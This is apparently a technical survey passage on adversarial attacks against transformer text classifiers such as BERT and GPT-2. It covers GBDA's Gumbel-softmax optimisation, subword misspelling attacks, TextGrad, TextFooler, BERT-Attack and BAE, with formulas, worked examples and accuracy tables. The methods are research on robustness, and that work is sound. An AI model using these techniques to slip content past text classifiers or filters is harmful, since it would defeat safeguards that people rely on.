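A random draw has no useful derivative. If a logit changes slightly, the drawn token usually stays the same and occasionally switches to a different one altogether. GBDA therefore gives the classifier a mixed embedding, in which each token's embedding $e_j$ counts in proportion to its probability:

$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} \pi_{ij}\, e_j .$$

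When one token has all the probability, this is just that token's embedding.

Suppose that only three tokens are possible at some position, "good", "fine" and "film", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax makes the probabilities more even when $T$ is high and more extreme when it is low. With the two-dimensional embeddings used earlier, (1, 0), (1.5, 0.5) and (−1, 2), the results are:

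| Temperature | "good" | "fine" | "film" | Mixed embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | (0.94, 0.30) |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | (1.03, 0.09) |

Neither mixture is the embedding of any word. Halving the temperature cuts the distance between the mixture and "good" from 0.31 to 0.09, but the mixture never reaches it. The classifier may respond to (0.94, 0.30) differently from how it responds to any real word, so the discretisation gap remains.

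The derivative of the loss with respect to a single logit has a familiar form. With $g_i$ for the gradient at the mixed embedding, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \Theta_{ik}} = \frac{\pi_{ik}}{T}\,\big(e_k - e(\pi_i)\big) \cdot g_i .$$

The dot product is HotFlip's swap score, with the displacement measured from the mixture instead of from a word. Let $g_i$ = (−0.2, −1.0), the gradient from the earlier example with its sign reversed because the attacker now wants to reduce the loss. At a temperature of 1, the derivatives are 0.19 for "good", −0.08 for "fine" and −0.12 for "film". A descent step lowers the logit of "good" and raises the other two. The next step computes a new gradient at the updated mixture, so the attack can reduce the weight on "film" if it turns out to be a bad choice, before selecting a final token.

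### Noise and temperature

GBDA also adds random noise to the logits, a technique that Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) developed in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* for training networks with discrete hidden variables and tested on handwritten digits. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which can be sampled by drawing $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating $-\log(-\log u)$. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total draws each token with exactly its softmax probability.

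Taking the highest total isn't differentiable, but a softmax over the noisy logits is:

$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\big)},$$

where $g_{ij}$ is now the noise. This is the Gumbel-softmax distribution. The noise does not depend on $\Theta$, so derivatives pass through the formula as if the noise were a constant.

In the three-word example, noise of −0.5, 1.2 and 0.1 would change the logits to 1.5, 2.2 and 0.1. "Fine" would then have the largest weight, 0.62 at a temperature of 1 and 0.79 at 0.5. Over many draws, it would have the largest weight 24% of the time at either temperature, because the temperature changes how close each mixture is to a single token but not which token has the largest weight.

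Jang and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the temperature. At a low temperature, the samples are almost one-hot, but the gradients vary a great deal from one sample to the next. Raising the temperature makes the gradients steadier but moves the samples further from one-hot. In practice, they start with a high temperature and gradually reduce it, though not to zero.

The noise should make it harder for the attack to settle on a mixture of tokens that fools the model only in exact proportions. The loss is an average over many mixtures, each dominated by a different combination of tokens, so a low average means that many of those combinations fool the model. Guo and colleagues did not test the attack without noise, so how much the noise contributes is unknown.

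The search starts close to the original text. Each original token has a logit of 12 or 15 and every other token a logit of 0, which gives the original token a probability of 84% or 99% with a vocabulary of 30,000. The attack then takes 100 steps with Adam, using ten noisy samples per step. Adam is a form of gradient descent that divides each logit's step by the recent size of its gradient. This scaling probably matters because the derivative above is proportional to the token's probability, which for a new token is at most about five in a million at the start, so plain gradient descent would hardly change its logit.

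### Penalties for nonsense and for changes of meaning

The full objective adds two penalties to the adversarial loss:

$$L(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi \sim \tilde P_\Theta}\Big[\ell_{\text{margin}}\big(e(\tilde\pi), y\big) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\, \text{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\, \rho(x, \tilde\pi)\Big].$$

The margin loss is zero once a wrong label leads the correct one by $\kappa$, so the attack doesn't damage the text further just to make the classifier more confident in the wrong label.

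NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the text under a language model that predicts each token from the ones before it. For a mixture of tokens, it is the cross-entropy between the weights at each position and the model's prediction. This term is meant to keep the text fluent. GBDA draws each token independently, and many tokens are only pieces of words, so without the term neighbouring pieces often fail to form a word. The language model must share the classifier's vocabulary, because the weights refer to entries in that vocabulary. No suitable model existed for BERT, so Guo and colleagues trained one on Wikipedia articles.

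A fluent sentence about something else would satisfy both of these terms. The third term, $\rho$, discourages that. It equals one minus BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token:

$$R(x, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \max_{j}\, u_i^\top v_j .$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_j$ are a language model's contextual embeddings of the tokens in the original and altered texts. The measure matches each original token with the most similar token in the altered text. The weights $w_i$ give rare tokens more influence, so losing "superb" from the film review would reduce the similarity more than losing "the".

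The evidence for the fluency penalty consists of examples. One is a news report about Turkey's application to join the European Union. The adversarial version written without the penalty contains "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations", while the version with it contains "eurozone Union" and accession talks "with Barcelona". The second version reads much better but is no longer true to the original. GPT-2 labels both as business news instead of world news.

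Guo and colleagues varied the similarity penalty more systematically, using AG News texts that they optimised on GPT-2 and tested on other models. A smaller $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ allowed more aggressive changes, and the attack needed fewer queries to reduce accuracy to a given level.

### Accuracy under attack

Guo and colleagues attacked three fine-tuned transformers: GPT-2, BERT, and XLM, a model trained on English and German. They took 1,000 random test texts from each dataset. After optimising $\Theta$ for a text, they drew up to 100 real texts from it and stopped at the first one that the classifier mislabelled. Accuracy before and after the attack was:

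| Dataset | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 99.2% → 5.2% | 99.1% → 7.6% | 99.2% → 7.1% |
| AG News | 94.8% → 6.6% | 94.4% → 5.4% | 95.1% → 3.5% |
| Yelp | 97.8% → 2.9% | 96.3% → 3.4% | 97.3% → 4.4% |
| IMDB | 93.8% → 7.6% | 87.6% → 0.1% | 93.0% → 1.8% |
| MNLI, second sentence altered | 81.7% → 2.8% | 76.9% → 5.4% | 84.6% → 5.5% |
| MNLI, first sentence altered | 81.7% → 11.0% | 76.9% → 13.1% | 84.6% → 11.3% |

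Some of the BERT figures from Guo and colleagues differ between versions of their paper. BERT's accuracy under attack is 2.5% on AG News and 3.0% on IMDB in the April 2021 preprint, but 3.5% and 1.8% in the version published that November. For unaltered AG News articles, the preprint gives BERT's accuracy as 94.2% in the text and 95.1% in the table. The published version gives 95.1% in both places, so that is the figure to use.

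Drawing up to 100 texts makes the attack much stronger than drawing one. Even if only 5% of draws fooled the classifier, 100 draws would include at least one success more than 99% of the time. The actual success rate per draw seems to be much higher, since a later paper by Aiwei Liu and others lists an average of 5.8 queries per text for GBDA on AG News.

A sentence-encoding model scored the altered texts between 0.80 and 0.98 for similarity to the originals, but such scores can miss a reversal of meaning. In one MNLI example, the first sentence is a warning that pesticide concentrations should not exceed certain official values. The second sentence originally contradicted it by stating that there is no maximum value. GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", and the classifier changed its answer to entailment. A person might well agree with the new answer, because the negation is gone.

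Readers could also usually spot the changes. In a test with more than 3,000 judgements, people on Mechanical Turk saw one unaltered Yelp review and one altered review and had ten seconds to pick the altered one. They were right 76.06% of the time for GBDA and 78.04% for BAE, an attack that uses BERT to propose replacement words. Guessing would give 50%. The test did not measure whether the altered reviews kept their sentiment.

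### Reusing the distribution on other models

An optimised matrix can supply an almost endless stream of altered texts, so an attacker can optimise it on one model and try the texts on another. Guo and colleagues optimised on GPT-2, drew up to 1,000 texts, and submitted them to BERT until it made a mistake. This needs only BERT's chosen label, whereas BERT-Attack, the strongest of the older attacks they compared it with, needs BERT's probabilities. BERT's accuracy under the two attacks, with the average number of queries and the similarity score, was:

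| Dataset | Unaltered | GBDA, optimised on GPT-2 | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 8.8% (107 queries, 0.69) | 10.6% (213 queries, 0.63) |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 2.6% (43 queries, 0.83) | 5.1% (273 queries, 0.77) |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 8.5% (116 queries, 0.92) | 11.4% (454 queries, 0.86) |

On Yelp, the transferred attack reduced BERT's accuracy more than the white-box attack on BERT itself, which left accuracy at 4.4%. But the transferred attack had ten times as many draws, and its texts were less similar to the originals (0.83 against 0.94), so the result is not evidence that GPT-2's gradients are more useful than BERT's own for attacking BERT.

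The same GPT-2 matrices also reduced accuracy on IMDB to 13.1% for ALBERT, 12.1% for XLNet and 17.4% for RoBERTa. Training data mattered more than the choice of target model. When Guo and colleagues optimised on a GPT-2 trained on IMDB and attacked a BERT trained on Yelp, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 26.1%, after an average of 319 queries. When they optimised on Yelp and attacked IMDB, it fell from 93.0% to 11.1%.

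Most of these figures involve dozens or hundreds of attempts on the second model, so they are not transfer rates in the usual sense. The paper doesn't report how often the same number of unoptimised draws would succeed. With T-PGD, random noise and repeated queries were enough for about half of the texts, so some of the success here may also come from making many attempts. GBDA later did badly against chat models.

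### Misspellings made from word pieces

HotFlip's character swaps need a gradient for each character, which BERT doesn't provide because it reads words and pieces of words. In *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) used Gumbel-softmax to misspell words. BERT's tokenizer splits an unfamiliar spelling into pieces, so "Boston" is a single token but "bosfon" becomes "bo", "sf" and "on". The attacker can calculate gradients for these pieces and use them to swap the middle one, which changes letters inside the word.

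The attack works as follows:

1. Rank the words by the size of the adversarial loss's gradient and select the top few.
2. Split each selected word into a long first piece, a long last piece, and whatever remains in the middle.
3. Optimise a distribution over replacements for the middle pieces, and leave everything else fixed.
4. Draw a text from the result. If the optimisation has failed, repeat with more words.

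A fluency constraint is no use for misspellings, so Liu and colleagues penalise visible changes instead. They render every piece as an image in Helvetica and pass it through an image-recognition network to get a visual embedding. One penalty measures the distance between the mixture's visual embedding and that of the original piece, and another measures the change in length. In published examples, "economy" becomes "econ0my" and "French" becomes "Fr€nch".

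Against BERT, the attack reduced accuracy to 3.2% on AG News, 4.0% on Yelp and 5.4% on IMDB. Liu and colleagues report that it beats GBDA on every dataset, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. For IMDB, they list accuracy under GBDA as 5.6%, whereas the GBDA paper reports 1.8%. The attack's clearer advantage is that it makes smaller edits. On AG News, the total edit distance, a count of changed characters, averaged 17.3 per text, compared with 76.3 for GBDA. DeepWordBug, a black-box character-level attack, left accuracy at 23.7%.

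Choosing the right words mattered more than either penalty. When words were selected at random, BERT's accuracy under attack on AG News was 54.2%. Removing both penalties lowered accuracy slightly, to 2.4%, but raised the edit distance to 37.8.

The attack also worked on models that label individual words, for instance to mark the names of people and organisations. On OntoNotes, a dataset for this task, it changed an average of about two characters per name and reduced BERT's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, from 87.6 to 5.8.

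Human judges labelled 90.3% of a sample of original AG News texts correctly and 80.8% of the altered ones. The edits seem to have obscured the topic of about one article in ten, a larger loss than in HotFlip's test on the same dataset. The judges also identified 93.4% of the misspelled words and could correct 82.4%.

### Choosing positions and words together

GBDA's matrix is far larger than it needs to be, since most successful attacks change only a few tokens. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, reduced the problem by separating two decisions. A variable $z_i$ between 0 and 1 controls whether position $i$ changes, and variables $u_{ij}$ control which of $m$ candidate tokens $s_{ij}$ replaces the original token $x_i$. In terms of embeddings, the relaxed input at position $i$ is

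$$(1 - z_i)\, e(x_i) + z_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_{ij}\, e(s_{ij}),$$

with the constraints

$$0 \le z_i \le 1, \quad \sum_i z_i \le k, \quad u_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j u_{ij} = 1 .$$

The constant $k$ is the number of tokens the attacker may change. The candidates come from a language model like BERT, and TextGrad removes known antonyms and pieces of words from them. It replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. With 50 candidates per position, the nine-word review needs at most 459 variables instead of 270,000.

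The relaxation is convex in that the permitted settings form a convex set, so any point on the line between two of them is also permitted. The attack can therefore take a gradient step and then move to the nearest permitted setting, which is easy to calculate. The loss is not convex, so this procedure is not guaranteed to find the best attack.

Suppose a step leaves three positions with $z$ = (0.9, 0.7, 0.4) and $k$ = 1. The total of 2.0 exceeds $k$, so the projection subtracts about 0.33 from each value and gives (0.57, 0.37, 0.07). It would also set any negative values to zero. Unlike the projection in the early embedding attacks, this one doesn't turn vectors into words.

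TextGrad treats the projected values as probabilities and draws 20 real texts from them at each step. It runs the classifier on those texts and updates $z$ and $u$ using the average gradient. The limit $k$ applies to the sum of the probabilities, so in this example about a quarter of draws would change two or three tokens instead of one. The loss is a margin loss with $\kappa$ = 0, plus a penalty for replacements that a masked language model finds less likely than the original. After 20 steps, the attack draws 20 more texts and keeps the successful one with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2. If none succeeds, it starts again with new random values, up to ten times.

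Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad with other attacks on BERT, including HotFlip and a greedy search that both used TextGrad's method of generating candidates. RTE and QNLI are two more datasets of text pairs. The success rates were:

| Dataset | HotFlip | Greedy search | GBDA | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.1% | 87.8% | 85.7% | 93.5% |
| MNLI | 54.4% | 88.2% | 93.4% | 94.1% |
| RTE | 45.5% | 60.7% | 68.2% | 71.9% |
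| QNLI | 48.1% | 68.0% | 63.5% | 70.5% |
| AG News | 49.3% | 60.4% | 70.3% | 74.5% |

TextGrad was also faster than GBDA, taking 3.65 seconds per text on SST-2 while GBDA took 11.44, and its texts had lower perplexity on every dataset in the table.

Part of TextGrad's lead over GBDA comes from restarts. Without them, its success rate was 91.9% on MNLI, 67.4% on RTE and 68.9% on AG News, slightly below GBDA's in each case. But GBDA had an advantage too, because it had no fixed limit on the number of tokens it could change, while TextGrad could change at most one for every four words of text.

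GBDA's 70.3% success rate on AG News is also far below the figure of about 96% that Guo and colleagues achieved by reducing accuracy from 95.1% to 3.5%. Hou and colleagues found GBDA's texts very poor at low settings of the similarity penalty, so on AG News they used the highest value in the range Guo's group had searched. That choice probably explains much of the difference.

On SST-2, TextGrad's adversarial texts fooled the model they were crafted on in 94% to 96% of cases and other models in 50% to 65%.

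The human evaluation is much less favourable. Hou and colleagues took 100 SST-2 sentences that both TextGrad and BAE had attacked successfully, and asked four people to label the altered versions as positive or negative. Their labels matched the original ones for only 43.5% of TextGrad's sentences and 39.75% of BAE's. Random guessing would match about half. The sample is small and included no unaltered sentences for comparison, but the result suggests that many of the classifier's apparent errors were correct labels for sentences whose sentiment had changed.

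The same problem may affect TextGrad's use in training. BERT models trained on its altered texts were 50.6% accurate under the TextGrad attack, compared with 6.0% after ordinary training and between 6% and 10% after training with four methods that perturb embeddings. But their accuracy on unaltered sentences was 80.4%, down from 93.1% with ordinary training. Some loss would be expected if many of the altered training texts no longer matched their labels.

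### Returning to real text

The three attacks deal with the discretisation gap at different points. During optimisation, the classifier in GBDA receives only mixtures of tokens. The noise keeps many of these mixtures close to single tokens, and a positive $\kappa$ adds a margin so that the attack can still succeed if replacing the mixture with real tokens weakens it. Some draws will still fail, so Guo and colleagues test one sampled text after another.

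Liu and colleagues add a second adversarial loss to the optimisation. For each mixture, they also build the text made of its highest-weighted pieces and compute the loss on that:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{margin}}\big(e(\tilde\pi), y\big) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{margin}}\big(e(\hat\pi), y\big),$$

where $\hat\pi$ has a 1 at the heaviest piece and 0 elsewhere. The gradient passes through $\hat\pi$ as if it were still the mixture. Jang and colleagues had proposed the same device, known as a straight-through estimator. The first term can explore many pieces at once, and the second checks whether the current favourite works by itself. The paper has no test without the second term, so its benefit is unmeasured.

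TextGrad computes its loss only on real texts, so a low loss always belongs to a text that the attacker could submit. The approximation is in the gradient, which describes small changes around a real text, but the attack uses it to adjust the probability of replacing whole tokens. This introduces the same kind of error as HotFlip's linear estimate. Averaging over 20 draws reduces the variation between samples but can't remove that error. Without restarts, removing the sampling lowered the success rate from 90.3% to 78.3% on SST-2 and from 68.9% to 54.2% on AG News.

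Even a sequence of real tokens can change before it reaches the classifier, because the attacker submits a string of characters and the model's tokeniser may split it differently. For example, GBDA might choose the tokens "jui" and "cy", which the tokeniser would turn into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens, and they computed all their accuracies after retokenising the text. Misspellings are more prone to this problem, because an altered token can merge with its neighbours. In Liu and colleagues' attack, 31.2% of words were tokenised differently, but this caused only 3% of attacks to fail.

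## Choosing replacement words from model predictions

Most of the attacks described so far compute a gradient, either on the target classifier or on a substitute for it. From 2018 onwards, a family of black-box attacks instead used two kinds of score that models output. The target classifier's label scores show which words matter to its decision and how much each replacement would change that decision. The scores that a masked language model such as BERT gives to the words in its vocabulary supply replacements that fit the context. Both kinds differ from GBDA's token logits, which are variables that the attacker adjusts by gradient descent.

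### Ranking words without a gradient

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, the paper that introduced DeepWordBug, start from the linear estimate behind the gradient attacks. A black-box attacker can't compute the derivatives in that estimate but can measure the change in the output directly. DeepWordBug replaces each token $x_i$ in turn with the classifier's symbol for an unknown word and records how far $F$, the score for the current label, falls:

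$$I_i = F(x_1, \ldots, x_i, \ldots, x_n) - F(x_1, \ldots, \text{unknown}, \ldots, x_n) .$$

This measurement has no linearisation error, but it needs one query per word, whereas one backward pass covers the whole text. It is also only a guide to the attack's effect, because the attack will put a different word or spelling in that position.

Later attacks delete or mask the word instead. In the film review "the plot is thin but the acting is superb", suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.88 for the full sentence, 0.35 without "superb", 0.87 without "plot" and 0.95 without "thin". The importance scores are then 0.53, 0.01 and −0.07. The attacker starts with "superb" and has no reason to change "thin", which already pushes the prediction toward "negative".

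For recurrent networks, Gao and colleagues also describe a score that takes less compute, the change in the output as the network processes each token. One forward pass gives this score for every token, but it doesn't account for the words that follow. A second score does this by comparing the network's output on the rest of the text with and without the token, and a weighted sum combines the two.

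### Replacing words with filtered neighbours

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, used a ranking of this kind to replace whole words. Their attack, TextFooler, takes its candidates from counter-fitted embeddings, which researchers have adjusted so that synonyms lie closer together and antonyms further apart. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn, rank the words by the resulting drop in the correct label's score, and discard very common words such as "the".
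2. For the most important word, find up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
3. Keep those with the same part of speech as the original word.
4. Put each one into the text and keep it only if a sentence-encoding model gives the new text a high enough similarity score.
5. Run the classifier on the remaining candidates. If any of them changes the label, choose the one that keeps the text most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that most lowers the correct label's score and go on to the next word.

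If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's importance. With two labels, that rise equals the drop in the original label's score, so the importance of "superb" would double to 1.06.

The paper describes the fourth step inconsistently. Its prose compares each candidate with the original text, but its pseudocode compares it with the latest altered version. Under the pseudocode, several small changes could each pass the filter but together move the text far from the original.

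Jin and colleagues attacked three kinds of classifier, using 1,000 test texts from each dataset. The last dataset contains real and fake news articles. Accuracy before and after the attack was:

| Dataset | Convolutional network | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 78.0% → 2.8% | 80.7% → 3.1% | 86.0% → 11.5% |
| IMDB | 89.2% → 0.0% | 89.8% → 0.3% | 90.9% → 13.6% |
| Yelp | 93.8% → 1.1% | 96.0% → 2.1% | 97.0% → 6.6% |
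| AG News | 91.5% → 1.5% | 91.3% → 3.8% | 94.2% → 12.5% |
| Fake news | 96.7% → 15.9% | 94.0% → 16.4% | 97.8% → 19.3% |

The attack needed roughly two to eight queries per word of text. It changed between 3.5% (a convolutional network on IMDB) and 22.0% (BERT on AG News) of the words. Fake news was the hardest dataset because the attack could easily make a real article look fake to the classifier but could rarely make a fake one look real.

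Ranking the words made a large difference in this experiment. When TextFooler changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy under attack was 68.3% on MR instead of 11.5%, and 80.8% on AG News instead of 12.5%. Removing the sentence-similarity filter made the attack slightly stronger and the texts worse. In the sentence "their computer animated faces are very expressive", the filtered attack replaced "expressive" with "affective", and the unfiltered one replaced it with "diction".

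### The earlier genetic search

TextFooler chooses a replacement for one word before it moves on to the next. An earlier black-box attack by Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, keeps a population of 60 altered texts and improves them over up to 20 generations. To alter a text, it picks a random word, finds its eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, and uses a language model to keep the four that best suit the context. It then inserts the one that most raises the target label's probability. Each new generation combines pairs of texts, favouring those that give the target label a higher probability. A child takes each word from either parent, so if one parent has replaced "plot" with "story" and the other has replaced "superb" with "excellent", the child can end up with both changes.

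The attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews against an LSTM, changing an average of 14.7% of the words, and on 70% of SNLI pairs, changing 23%. A greedy version that applied the same alterations to a single text succeeded on only 52% of the reviews. Jin and colleagues report a 99.7% success rate for TextFooler against an LSTM on IMDB, with 5.1% of the words changed, but the two attacks used different filters, so the difference may not come from the search.

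### Taking candidates from a masked language model

A word has one embedding for all its senses, so its embedding neighbours are the same whatever sentence it appears in. For example, "broke" can be a candidate to replace "poor" in "the restaurant service was poor". Jin and colleagues give a similar example, in which TextFooler changed "one man shows the ransom money to the other" to "one man testify the ransom money to the other". Two attacks published in April 2020 took their candidates from BERT's predictions instead.

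Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, keep the two uses of model scores apart:

1. Mask each word in turn, run the target classifier, and rank the words by the drop in the correct label's logit. Only a fixed percentage of top-ranked words may change.
2. Run an ordinary BERT, without the target's extra training, on the complete text. At each position, take its highest-scoring predictions as candidates.
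3. Remove very common words and, for sentiment tasks, antonyms listed in a dictionary.
4. Try the candidates on the target classifier, starting with the most important word. Stop if the label changes; otherwise, keep the candidate with the lowest logit for the correct label and continue.

In the second step, BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible to BERT instead of masking it. The predictions then tend to be closer to that word in meaning, and a single pass through BERT supplies the candidates for every position. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would be an equally good prediction. When BERT splits a word into several pieces, the attack has to combine predictions for the pieces. Taking 50 predictions for each of two pieces gives 2,500 combinations, which BERT-Attack ranks by perplexity. Skipping words that BERT splits raised accuracy under attack on Yelp from 5.1% to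 7.1%.

Against BERT classifiers, Li, Ma and colleagues report the following accuracies, with the share of words changed and the average number of queries in brackets:

| Dataset | Before the attack | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 97.8% | 15.5% (1.1%, 1,558) | 19.3% (11.7%, 4,403) | 58.3% (1.1%, 28,508) |
| Yelp | 95.6% | 5.1% (4.1%, 273) | 6.6% (12.8%, 743) | 31.0% (10.1%, 6,137) |
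| IMDB | 90.9% | 11.4% (4.4%, 454) | 13.6% (6.1%, 1,134) | 45.7% (4.9%, 6,493) |
| AG News | 94.2% | 10.6% (15.4%, 213) | 12.5% (22.0%, 357) | 51% (16.9%, 3,495) |
| SNLI, second sentence altered | 89.4% | 7.4% (12.4%, 16) | 4.0% (18.5%, 60) | 14.7% (20.8%, 613) |

The genetic search's results for fake news and IMDB come from only 50 texts each. The TextFooler figures for Yelp differ from those in the TextFooler paper, which gives an original accuracy of 97.0%, 13.9% of words changed and 827 queries.

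BERT-Attack's advantage in accuracy is only about 2 to 4 percentage points on the four classification datasets, but it needs far fewer queries and usually fewer changes. On IMDB it took 16 seconds per text, compared with 42 for TextFooler and 2,582 for the genetic search. Replacing "story" with "plot" changed the predicted label of one review from negative to positive. TextFooler did better on SNLI's second sentences, which average eight words. Li, Ma and colleagues suggest that predictions from context are less suitable for very short texts.

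*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks each word in order of importance and takes BERT's top 50 predictions as candidate replacements. It removes common words and, for sentiment tasks, antonyms, and it requires a replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word. The altered text must also have a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original, as measured by a sentence-encoding model. Like TextFooler, BAE chooses the most similar candidate that changes the predicted label or, if none does, the one that most lowers the correct label's probability.

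BAE can also insert a new word beside an existing one, by placing the mask there. Its accuracies against BERT were:

| Attack | Amazon | Yelp | IMDB | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| TextFooler | 30.0% | 27.0% | 32.0% | 30.7% |
| BAE, replacement only | 36.0% | 31.0% | 46.0% | 44.1% |
| BAE, insertion only | 20.0% | 25.0% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| BAE, either at each position | 11.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% | 20.3% |
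| BAE, replacement then insertion | 14.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 19.2% |

The first three test sets contain only 100 texts each, so differences of a few points mean little. Their texts are also short, averaging 10 to 18 words, unlike the long Yelp and IMDB reviews in the previous table.

When it only replaced words, BAE was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on all four datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan attribute this to the classifier and the language model starting from the same weights, so the words BERT predicts may have little effect on a BERT classifier. That can't be the whole explanation, because BERT-Attack also uses BERT's predictions and usually beats TextFooler. BAE's filters for part of speech and sentence similarity probably weaken it too, since BERT-Attack uses neither during its search.

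Insertions accounted for much of BAE's strength. On MR, 24.3% of the texts were vulnerable when BAE could either replace or insert words but not when it could only replace them. Only 12.9% were vulnerable when it could do either but not when it could only insert words. BAE's insertions made BERT label "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises" as negative, although the attack had added only favourable adjectives and the out-of-place word "platform".

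Training on such texts gave limited protection. BERT's accuracy rose from 11.5% to 18.7% under TextFooler on MR, and from 7.9% to 23.1% under BERT-Attack on MNLI. Alzantot and colleagues found no benefit from adding 1,000 of their altered reviews to the training data, even though the retrained classifier labelled those 1,000 almost perfectly.

### Why a fluent word can reverse the meaning

A masked language model gives both "good" and "bad" a high score in "the film was ___", because people write both sentences. With the original word hidden, nothing in the sentence indicates which one the reviewer meant.

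Using the classifier's scores to choose among the candidates makes this problem worse. Suppose the original word is "good", BERT proposes "great", "fine" and "bad", and the classifier gives the resulting sentences probabilities of 0.97, 0.80 and 0.05 of being positive. An attack that picks the word with the largest drop in probability will choose "bad". The classifier is right about the new sentence, but this still counts as a successful attack. This search finds words that change the sentiment more reliably when the classifier is better at recognising sentiment.

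Antonym filters remove only the pairs they list. In one example from *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), BAE's original implementation replaced "fine" with "bad" in a film review. Li, Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that BERT-Attack's candidates can include antonyms, even though the attack doesn't mask the original word. Some harmful swaps don't involve antonyms. If the premise is "a kid with red hat is running", changing the hypothesis from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" makes a claim that the premise doesn't support.

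Sentence-similarity scores do not reliably detect changes in meaning. Insertions get high scores because every original word remains, even when the added word reverses the meaning, as when "the film was good" becomes "the film was hardly good". BAE's combination of replacement and insertion had higher similarity scores than replacement alone, but human judges agreed with the original label less often.

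### Estimating a gradient from outputs

The outputs can also stand in for the gradient itself. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, adapted a black-box image attack that estimates derivatives by changing the input slightly and measuring the difference in output. Text allows no slight changes, so their method, DiscreteZOO, uses neighbouring words. If $e$ is the current word's embedding, $e_k$ a neighbour's, and $f$ the quantity the attacker wants to increase, the slope towards that neighbour is the change in $f$ divided by the distance. Averaging over a set $N$ of neighbours gives

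$$\hat g = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{k \in N} \frac{f(e_k) - f(e)}{\|e_k - e\|}\, u_k, \qquad u_k = \frac{e_k - e}{\|e_k - e\|} .$$

To obtain each $f(e_k)$, the attacker puts word $k$ into the text and queries the classifier. The embeddings come from a public set, on the assumption that it resembles the target's own. The attack adds a multiple of $\hat g$ to $e$ and moves to the word with the highest cosine similarity, provided that this does not lower $f$. (The printed update subtracts the estimate, but the text and the pseudocode add it.)

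In the earlier two-dimensional example, if the loss is linear, replacing "good" with "fine" raises it by 0.6, and replacing it with "film" raises it by 1.6. Dividing each increase by the distance to the new word gives slopes of 0.85 and 0.57. The average of the two directions, weighted by these slopes, is (0.1, 0.5), which has the same direction as the true gradient, (0.2, 1.0), and half its length. The direction is correct because the two neighbours lie in perpendicular directions that span the whole plane. With ten or 25 neighbours in a space of hundreds of dimensions, the estimate can recover only the part of the gradient that lies along their directions. A curved loss adds further error, as it does for HotFlip.

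DiscreteZOO also stops early if a sampled neighbour changes the label. When a word has only a few permitted replacements, the method therefore tries them all before using the estimated gradient.

### How much the search matters

Complete attacks can differ in both their search method and their candidate replacements, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. *Searching for a Search Method* isolates the effect of the search by running each method on the same candidates with the same filters. Importance ranking visits each of a text's $W$ words once and tries up to $T$ replacements for it, so the number of replacements it tries grows with $W \times T$. Greedy search reconsiders every word after each change, so this number grows with $W^2 \times T$, and beam search multiplies that by the beam's width.

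The benchmark took candidates from counter-fitted embeddings and from two dictionaries of word meanings, HowNet and WordNet. It also tested particle swarm optimisation, a population method that pulls each text towards its own best earlier version and the best version found by the whole group. On Yelp reviews, the success rates against BERT, with the average number of queries in brackets, were:

| Search | Embedding neighbours | HowNet | WordNet |
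|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Ranking by gradient size | 33.2% (55) | 77.6% (189) | 53.7% (94) |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam of 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

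Changing the source of candidate words usually matters more than changing the search method. Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and candidate source, particle swarm succeeded only 1.2% more often than beam search with a width of 8, and it used several times as many queries. Genetic search beat the same beam search in one of them. *Searching for a Search Method* recommends importance ranking for long texts or when queries are limited, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise.

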